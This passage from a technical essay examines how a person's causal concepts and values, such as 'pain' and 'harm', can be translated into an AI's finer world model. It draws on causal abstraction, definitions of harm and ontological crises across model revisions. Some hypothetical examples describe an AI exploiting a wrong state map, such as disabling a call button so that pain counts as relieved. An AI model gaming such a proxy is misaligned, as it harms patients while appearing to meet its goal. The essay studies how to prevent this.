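Beckers therefore adds two requirements. The models must agree on chains of influence, meaning which changes lead step by step to which others, both in general and when the remaining variables keep their actual values. They must also agree on sufficiency, meaning which values guarantee which others, step by step, whatever happens to the remaining variables.

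The throws-only model fails both requirements. When both children throw, a model has a chain to the shattering from Suzy's throw but not from Billy's only if it includes BH, which stays at 0. Billy's throw also guarantees that the bottle shatters in the throws-only model but not in the fine one, where his rock may arrive after the bottle has broken. Keeping BH in the person's model is enough to repair this, even if SH is dropped, and the Halpern-Pearl definition then again counts only Suzy's throw as a cause. Beckers's requirements don't yet cover models that merge variables, as T merges the two drugs.

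Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour (2024), in *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality using Abstraction-Refinement*, note that earlier work on causal abstraction didn't relate causes in the abstract model to causes in the concrete one. Their method looks for the cause of a failure in two simplified models of a control system. One contains only some of the system's possible runs, so any example found there is real. The other contains all of them plus some extra ones, so anything that holds in every run there also holds in the real system. If a check fails, the method refines the model and tries again. In tests on a simulated car that must climb a hill, a lunar lander and an F-16 autopilot, it was several orders of magnitude faster than searching the full model. Every cause it reports is genuine, but it can miss some. An AI could use such a method to find causes in its own model. The method doesn't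 repair a person's model, because it builds its simplified models to suit the question, and the person's variables are already fixed.

### Harm compared with a default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define harm by comparing an action with a default action, such as giving a placebo or following standard practice. For an action a, a default ā and a context u, their simplest definition amounts to

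harm = max{0, U(result of ā in u) − U(result of a in u)}.

Expected harm is the average harm over contexts. Benefit is defined the same way, with the two utilities swapped. Expected benefit minus expected harm equals the gain in expected utility over the default.

In their example, half of untreated patients die. A gentle treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. A risky one cures 80% and kills the other 20%. With either one, 80% of patients survive. If survival is worth 1 and the default is no treatment, the gentle treatment has an expected benefit of 0.3 and no harm. The risky one has an expected benefit of 0.4 and an expected harm of 0.1, because half of the patients it kills would have lived. Doctors prefer the gentle treatment, but an AI that maximises survival is indifferent between the two.

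An exact transformation does not preserve this distinction. If 50% of patients survive untreated and 80% survive treated, the expected harm of treatment can be anything from 0 to 0.2, depending on how many of the 20% who die when treated would have lived without treatment. A uniform transformation preserves the distinction if both the action and the default are allowed interventions, because each of the two utilities in the formula then matches between the two models in every context.

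Richens and colleagues call an action strictly harmful if another action has at least as high an expected utility and a lower expected harm. They prove that, under mild conditions, maximizing any objective that scores only the action, its circumstances and its outcome will lead to a strictly harmful action after some change in how outcomes arise. The carried-over utility is such an objective, even with a perfect state map. To avoid harm reliably, the AI has to compute counterfactuals and subtract a penalty for harm. This can be done without giving up much benefit. In their model of the drug aripiprazole, a dose somewhat below the most effective one cut expected harm by 90% and the treatment effect by only 2%.

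The default also has to be translated into the fine model, and the amount of harm can depend on which drug is chosen, as it did for avoidable pain. Suppose D2 is inert, the person's default is "treat", and an AI leaves an injured patient untreated. The harm is 9 in the person's model. In the fine model, it is 9 if "treat" means giving D1 and 0 if it means giving D2.

Penalising harm doesn't correct a wrong state map. With the report map and a default of giving the drug, disabling the call button scores 0 and the default scores −1, so disabling the button counts as a benefit of 1 and no harm. With the signal map, the same action counts as a harm of 9.

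### Harm compared with a default utility

Comparing with what would have happened goes wrong in cases like the bottle. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, describe a military drone that bombs what turns out to be a refugee camp, just before rebels would have killed everyone in it. The refugees would have died anyway, but we would still say that the drone harmed them. The paper's definition has two conditions:

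- The outcome is worse than a *default utility*, roughly what the person was entitled to expect.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one, in the sense of Halpern and Pearl.

*Strict harm* also requires that the alternative would not have led to anything worse. If the drone's model includes a variable for whether the rebels' attack kills the refugees, we can hold it at its actual value, "no", and the bombing counts as harm. If a constructive abstraction drops both that variable and the one for deaths from the bomb, only the bombing and the planned attack together count as harm.

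Beckers and colleagues use another example to show that a judgement of harm can depend on which alternatives are available. A self-driving car swerves into a safety fence and injures its driver, Bob, because it would otherwise have hit a stationary car and injured him more severely. The default is that Bob is unhurt. If we hold fixed that the car never hit the stationary one, not swerving would have left Bob unhurt, so the swerve harmed him. It didn't strictly harm him, because he would actually have fared worse without it. But Bob says that the system could have alerted him and that he would have avoided both collisions. If he is right and the model includes that option, the harm was strict. If an abstraction leaves "alert Bob" out of the allowed interventions, the swerve doesn't count as strict harm, which favours the manufacturer. If the abstraction also drops the variables for the two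 collisions, the swerve doesn't count as harm at all.

The default utility can't be computed from either model. Failing to give a friend golf clubs and failing to tip a waiter can have the same causal structure and utilities, but in the United States only the waiter can expect to receive anything. A default that is a single number carries over unchanged, but if it depends on circumstances, the coarse context has to include them.

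The two teams disagree about whether the default should be an action or a utility. Beckers and colleagues object that, under Richens and colleagues' definition, an agent who takes the default action can never do harm. For example, a doctor who follows the guidelines and triggers a rare, severe allergic reaction would not have harmed the patient. Richens and colleagues reply that the definition based on default utilities classifies some harmless actions as harmful and is too hard to compute for large models. They also offer a more general version of their definition that follows particular causal paths and can deal with cases like the drone. But that version needs the paths to be in the model, so dropping intermediate variables affects it as well.

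| What the definitions of harm need | Exact transformation | Uniform transformation | Constructive abstraction, complete cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility of the actual outcome | preserved on average | preserved | preserved |
| Result of an alternative, case by case | can be lost | preserved if allowed | preserved if it sets complete cells |
| Default action | needs a coarse counterpart | needs a coarse counterpart | must set complete cells |
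| Default utility | person supplies it | person supplies it | person supplies it |
| Intermediate variables to hold fixed | can be lost | can be lost | can be lost |

### What values about responsibility require

A map for such values has to represent different people's acts separately. If two doctors each give a drug, their decisions need separate coarse variables, even though a single treatment variable predicts pain well. The allowed interventions have to include the default and every alternative that the person holding the values thinks someone could have taken. The models also have to agree in each context, because blame concerns particular cases.

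The remaining problem is which intermediate variables to keep. One solution is to take the candidate causes from the person's model, such as "Suzy's throw", and let the AI hold any variable of its own model at its actual value. This gives the right answer for the bottle even if the person's model has no variable for the hits. The solution also doesn't depend much on the exact definition of a cause. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* notes that another definition based on counterfactuals could replace Halpern and Pearl's without affecting the rest of its account.

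But extra detail can also produce causes that few people would accept. Suppose a nurse takes a painkiller from the left of two identical bottles. Let C = 1 if the nurse chooses the left bottle, L = 1 if the patient gets a tablet from the left bottle, and R = 1 if the patient gets one from the right. Then L = C, R = not C, and relief = L or R. If we hold R at 0 and change the choice, the patient gets no tablet. The choice of the left bottle therefore counts as a cause of the relief, although the right one would have worked just as well. If we leave L and R out of the model, we get the sensible result that the choice made no difference.

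The story in which Billy throws only if Suzy doesn't has the same equations as this case once we add a variable for Suzy's rock hitting. Dropping the intermediate variables gives the wrong verdict in that story but the right one here. No condition that uses only the equations can distinguish the two cases, so the person has to say whether it matters which route led to the result.

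## Combining abstractions when the AI revises its world model

So far the AI's model has stayed fixed. An AI that learns will eventually replace its model, and the new one may not contain the variables that the state map refers to. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis. In the paper's example, an agent has to keep a region at a certain temperature, and its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model that has no atoms, its goal no longer assigns a value to anything. De Blanc considers defining the goal by the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same when the model changes, but rejects this because inputs are only a proxy that the agent may manipulate, a defect that the report map shares.

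### From a corridor of four cells to one of five

De Blanc solves this by looking for a function φ from the new model's states to the old model's states, and using U(φ(state)) as the new utility function. φ can be random, in which case each new state can map to several old states and gets the average of their utilities, weighted by probability.

The method applies to models with finitely many hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the hidden state changes, and the agent receives a sensor reading. To find φ, a program also looks for a function in the opposite direction and adjusts the two together until each model can simulate the other. Starting from a state in the new model, it should make little difference whether we predict the result of an action directly, or translate the state into the old model, predict there and translate back. The two models should also predict similar sensor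 readings. The program adds up the mismatches, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, and searches for the two functions that make the total smallest.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right end of a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four cells and then discovers that it has five. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. The search got stuck at several different answers, and the best of ten runs gave this map:

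| New cell | Old cell |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with probability about 1/2 each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The right end keeps a utility of 1 and every other cell gets 0, which matches intuition. This goal is easy to carry over because the right end has its own sensor reading. If the agent had instead wanted to stand in the old third cell, the same map would give new cell 4 a utility of 1 and new cell 3 about 0.5, so the agent would go to cell 4. That is correct if the programmer meant "one step from the right end" and wrong if the programmer meant "two steps from the left end". Both descriptions referred to the same cell in the old corridor, so which one the programmer meant can't be determined from the structure of the models.

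De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it becomes intractable for large models. It also can't handle the quantum example as stated, since neither physical model is a small list of states.

### Chaining two state maps

The AI doesn't need to search for φ when the new model only adds detail and the AI knows how the old variables arise from the new ones. Let τ be the state map from the old fine model to the person's model, and ρ the map from the new fine model to the old one. The chained map applies ρ and then τ, so the carried-over utility is U(τ(ρ(state))). For example, the AI may learn that two nerve fibres, F1 and F2, carry the pain signal, and that the old variable S was 1 whenever either fibre was active. Under the signal map, "pain" then means that F1 or F2 is active.

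Rubenstein and colleagues prove that exact transformations chain, and Beckers and Halpern state the same for uniform ones (their theorem prints the two maps in the wrong order). For uniform transformations, the proof takes one line:

τ(ρ(M_new(u, i))) = τ(M_old(ρ_U(u), ω_ρ(i))) = M_coarse(τ_U(ρ_U(u)), ω_τ(ω_ρ(i))).

The first step uses the agreement between the two fine models, and the second uses the agreement between the old fine model and the person's model.

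Both theorems require the two steps to use the same old model with the same list of allowed interventions. Suppose ω_ρ translates a newly understood action, such as switching off the ward's power, as do(K=1). If the old test of the report map left out do(K=1), the theorems don't cover that action. Exact transformations also require both steps to use the same probabilities for the old model. If the old test assumed that call buttons never break, and the new model implies that 1% are broken, the two exact transformations don't compose. Uniform transformations avoid this second problem because they hold for every distribution.

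τ-abstractions chain too, if the lists match. When ρ sends the states compatible with an intervention x to exactly those compatible with y, and τ sends those to exactly the ones compatible with z, the chained map translates x as z. The derived translations therefore agree with the translations made in two steps.

### Why strong abstraction does not chain

Strong abstraction requires the models to agree on every fine intervention that has a translation, and a chained map can translate interventions that the first map alone cannot. Let the binary variables X1 and X2 record whether a patient gets each of two drugs. Let Y = X1 + X2 be the number of drugs the patient gets, and let Z be 1 when Y is at least 1, meaning that the patient is treated. The first model contains only X1 and X2, the second only Y, and the third only Z. Factors outside the models determine the variables' values.

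| Intervention on the drugs | Translation into Y | Translation into Z by the chained map |
|---|---|---|
| do(X1=0) | none, since Y can be 0 or 1 | ∅ |
| do(X1=1) | none, since Y can be 1 or 2 | do(Z=1) |
| do(X1=0, X2=0) | do(Y=0) | do(Z=0) |
| do(X1=1, X2=0) | do(Y=1) | do(Z=1) |
| do(X1=1, X2=1) | do(Y=2) | do(Z=1) |

Interventions that set only X2 behave like those on X1. The model with Y is a strong abstraction of the model with the drugs, because the two agree wherever a translation exists and every intervention on Y has a counterpart. The model with Z is a strong abstraction of the model with Y for the same reasons. But the combination is not a strong abstraction, because the chained map translates do(X1=0) as doing nothing. If the patient was getting only drug 1, that intervention changes Z from 1 to 0, and no single context of the coarse model can give both values.

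Each step is also constructive, since there is only one coarse variable and one cell. So constructive abstraction, as Beckers and Halpern literally define it, isn't transitive either. An AI that checked each revision separately would not detect the failure.

This is the partial-cell problem again, and translating only interventions on complete cells fixes it here too. Each variable in the person's model had a cell of old variables, and its new cell is the union of those variables' cells in the new model. Setting this whole union sets each of the smaller cells completely, so the intervention can be translated at both steps and the agreement holds for the combined abstraction. In the example, the cell for Z is {X1, X2}, so do(X1=0) is no longer translated because it sets only part of the cell. Every intervention on the person's model still has a counterpart, because each step provides one.

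The repaired abstraction also inherits the old one's omissions. K was a leftover variable in the old model, so every new variable from which the AI computes K, such as a flat battery or a cut wire, is also left over. The AI's own actions need a new test at each revision, at least those the old model could not describe.

Distributed abstraction can fail to chain even with complete cells. Take a dial with three positions and a switch with two, which makes six states. The old model records whether the dial is at the top and whether the switch is on. The person's model records whether the switch is on and whether those two answers differ. Each step is a distributed abstraction, the second after a change of coordinates by XOR. For the chained map, we can count the fine states behind each coarse state:

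| | Answers agree | Answers differ |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off | 2 | 1 |
| Switch on | 1 | 2 |

If each coarse variable had its own cell, every count would be a product of one number for the row, one for the column and one for the leftover variables. The products of the two diagonals would then be equal, but here they are 4 and 1. An invertible change of coordinates can't alter the counts, so it can't repair the chain. The argument doesn't apply to networks of real-valued units, which have infinitely many states.

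### Building composition into the definition

Several researchers avoid such surprises by requiring from the start that abstractions chain. They use category theory, which studies objects and the arrows between them. In a category, an arrow from A to B and an arrow from B to C always combine into an arrow from A to C, so anyone who treats abstractions as arrows has to show that they chain. The example of the two drugs shows that literal strong abstractions can fail to chain when one state map is applied after the other, so they cannot be the arrows of a category that combines arrows this way.

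*Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* defines an arrow by an assignment of fine variables to coarse ones, a function that computes each coarse value, and a probability distribution over fine settings for each coarse intervention. An arrow therefore maps coarse interventions to fine ones, and intervening on a coarse variable always sets every fine variable assigned to it. Suppose one arrow maps "treat the patient" to one drug with probability 0.9 and both drugs with probability 0.1, and another maps "one drug" to either drug with equal probability. Chaining them maps "treat the patient" to drug 1 alone with probability 0.45, drug 2 alone with probability 0.45, and both with probability 0.1.

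Englberger and Dhami define abstraction so that causal models form a category, and point to the smaller category of all models that implement a given one. If the given model is the person's, this smaller category is a natural setting for an AI that learns. Each object is a possible fine model with its map to the person's model, and an arrow between two objects is a revision that preserves the translation. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* says that their definition needs a fix, after which it matches the stricter mechanism-level abstraction. That paper also distinguishes abstractions that map interventions upwards from those that map them downwards. The two-drug example goes wrong only in the upward direction, because downward translation starts from the person's interventions and so never has to translate do(X1=0).

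Other work extends chaining to many models at once. *Networks of Causal Abstractions* (2025) proves that its abstractions can be chained, and uses this to order a network of models from fine to coarse. *The Relativity of Causal Knowledge* (2025) uses related mathematics to describe how causal knowledge changes as it passes between subjects with different perspectives. A hospital with several AI systems and several people would need something like this, since two chains of abstractions between the same two models might translate "pain" differently.

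None of these accounts determines which maps to use. Stuart Armstrong, who studies the same problem under the name *model splintering*, has also arranged models into a category, but concedes in slides that transitions between models in this category are "not so easy to understand".

### Errors over ten revisions

Real revisions rarely fit the old model perfectly, so we also need to know how errors combine. *Compositional Abstraction Error* shows that Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of error, can be small for each of two steps but large for both together. In its reference model, two air conditioners affect the temperature of a room. One simplification removes the influence of the second air conditioner, and another then removes the influence of the first. With both machines at their highest setting, the divergence is 0.22 for one step and 0.39 for the other, but 1.52 for the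 two combined. The reference model gives a 39% chance of a temperature above the lowest value, and the final model gives about 1% (the paper prints 0.01%, which doesn't match its other numbers). The total divergence can be arbitrarily large, however small the divergence of each step. De Blanc's search minimises divergences of this kind, so a low divergence at every revision wouldn't guarantee a good translation after several.

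The paper's own measure is the *Jensen–Shannon distance*, which depends on how well someone could tell from one outcome which of two models produced it. It is 0 if the models predict the same and 1 if their predictions never overlap. The error of an abstraction is the largest distance for any choice of coarse variables to set, and the paper proves that

error of the chain ≤ error of the first step + error of the second step.

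For the air conditioners, the two steps have errors of 0.20 and 0.22, and the chain has an error of 0.37. (The paper computes these with natural logarithms. On the scale from 0 to 1, each is about a fifth larger.) Because the distance can't exceed 1, the bound eventually guarantees nothing. With an error of 0.1 per revision, this happens after ten revisions.

The same rule holds for the largest difference in the probability of any event, which is easier to interpret. Suppose that at each of ten revisions, the new definition of "pain" misses 2% of the untreated, injured patients whom the previous one counted. The chained map then misses at most 20% of them, or about 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰) if each revision misses patients independently of the others. At 18%, the average utility of leaving such a patient untreated rises from −10 to about −8.2, yet a hospital that tolerated errors of up to 5% per revision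 would have approved all ten.

An AI that optimises could cause a larger error than this average. Each revision may add a different kind of patient whose pain doesn't count, and the AI needs to find only one kind that it can bring about, because the error for those patients is 10.

The total worst-case error can exceed the sum of the revisions' errors if the state maps stretch distances. If one revision has an error of α in the old model's units, and the old state map can stretch distances by a factor λ, the chain's error grows by up to λα. Suppose each of ten revisions has an error of 0.001. If no map stretches distances, they add at most 0.01 in total. If every map can double distances, the first revision adds up to 0.002 and the tenth up to 1.024, for a total of about 2.05. We can prevent this growth by translating each revision all the way back to the person's model and measuring its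 error there. *Compositional Abstraction Error* objects to choosing a distance on coarse variables that a modeller has just invented. That objection is much weaker when the aim is to carry over values, because the person's variables and utility function already exist.

### Chaining or starting again

If the AI ignored its old map at each revision and derived a new one directly from the person's model, errors would not accumulate. The AI could also use distinctions that the old model lacked. For instance, if the old model had no variable for the call button, the AI may have chosen a map that it can now see is wrong, and chaining would preserve the mistake.

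Deriving a new map after each revision is risky because the person's model leaves so much open. With six binary variables there are 2⁶⁴ ways to divide the fine states into "pain" and "no pain", and a seventh variable raises this to 2¹²⁸ without adding any constraints from the person's model. If each derivation has a 1% chance of producing something like the report map, the chance of this happening at least once in ten revisions is almost 10%. Chaining takes that risk only once, but an error in the first map carries through every later revision. Chaining also keeps what the person has already settled, such as that breaking a call button doesn't relieve pain, provided the AI translates that statement along with the map.

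The two methods work best as a check on each other. The AI can chain the old map, derive a new one independently, look for situations within its reach where the two results disagree, and ask about those. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both methods may rest on the same mistaken belief.

Lang and Forré give a condition for moving to a richer model when values are weights on features. There must be a linear function that recovers the old features from the new ones and also fits what the evaluator believes about them. Recovering the features isn't enough, because a new model might compute the old pain signal perfectly and still misrepresent when a nurse believes a patient is in pain. The AI would then misinterpret the nurse's feedback.

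Sometimes the abstractions can't be chained because ρ itself is in doubt. Suppose the AI's old variable S splits into a nerve signal and a feeling of distress, which a new drug can separate. Nothing in the old model determines which of the two S referred to, so the AI faces the pointers problem between two of its own models. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong places such cases on a continuum, from whether a car painted a new colour is still a car, which has an obvious answer, to extreme changes of ontology, where it can be unclear what to do.

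### When the old model was false

A large error between the old model and the new one may only mean that the AI has learned something. *Compositional Abstraction Error* makes the general point that a model can differ from its reference and be closer to reality. Suppose the AI used to believe that both painkillers work and then finds that D2 is inert. The old model is now a poor abstraction of the new one, since they disagree about every injured patient who gets only D2. But S still means the pain signal, and the old state map is still right. An AI that kept a translation only when its old model remained a good abstraction of the new one would discard a correct translation.

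*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) describes how an agent might revise its beliefs after its model is refuted. The agent assigns probabilities to several causal models and drops those that gave an observation probability zero. If no model it believed in survives, it adopts another set of beliefs, which the theory specifies for every possible surprise. For example, the colonial governor who paid for dead cobras revises his beliefs this way when the number of cobras rises.

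Other agents never observe anything that contradicts their false beliefs. In another of the paper's examples, a tribe performs a ritual before every sunrise, believing that the sun would not rise otherwise. It never skips a day, so it never sees evidence against the belief. Halpern and colleagues call this a *steady state*, in which the best action according to the agent's beliefs produces only observations that those beliefs can explain. An AI that always gives D1 and D2 together is in the same position and will go on believing that D2 works until D1 runs out.

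Their framework uses a fixed set of variables that includes utility. The equations can turn out to be wrong, but what the agent values can't disappear from the model, whereas de Blanc's problem arises when it does.

Suppose the AI's old model contained a single pain centre, which injury switches on and either drug switches off. It then learns that no such centre exists. Injury switches on two separate circuits, one that keeps the patient awake and one that causes distress. D1 silences the wakefulness circuit and D2 silences the distress circuit. The person's "pain" could keep its old meaning, activity in the pain centre, or pass to a successor:

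| Treatment of an injured patient | Old concept | Wakefulness circuit | Distress circuit | Either circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| D1 | −1 | −1 | −11 | −11 |
| D2 | −1 | −11 | −1 | −11 |
| D1 and D2 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

If the AI keeps its old concept of pain, it will conclude that nobody has ever been in pain, and it will treat no one. The person can't have meant that, because they have met people in pain and were never committed to the anatomy in the AI's old model. But the concept of a ghost's happiness needs no successor, because nobody has met a ghost. So whether a concept should have a successor depends largely on whether the person has used it for things that the new model still contains under another description.

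Choosing the successor is harder. De Blanc's criterion would favour the one whose behaviour best matches the old model's predictions, which might be wakefulness if the old model had predicted sleep in great detail. Most people would probably choose distress. The AI can postpone the choice here, because giving both drugs is at least as good as any alternative under all three successors. If the patient is allergic to D2, the AI has to ask which successor to use.

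There is also a case for keeping the old concept. An AI that moves to the nearest successor at every revision can end up far from where it began, as happened with the ten small losses of "pain", and no single step will look like a change of values. Keeping a record of the person's original examples and statements helps, because the AI can test each new successor against that record rather than against the previous successor. The record may not be enough, though. If the person has only met patients in whom both circuits were active, their past use of "pain" doesn't determine which circuit they care about, and they may have no settled view until someone describes the difference to them.
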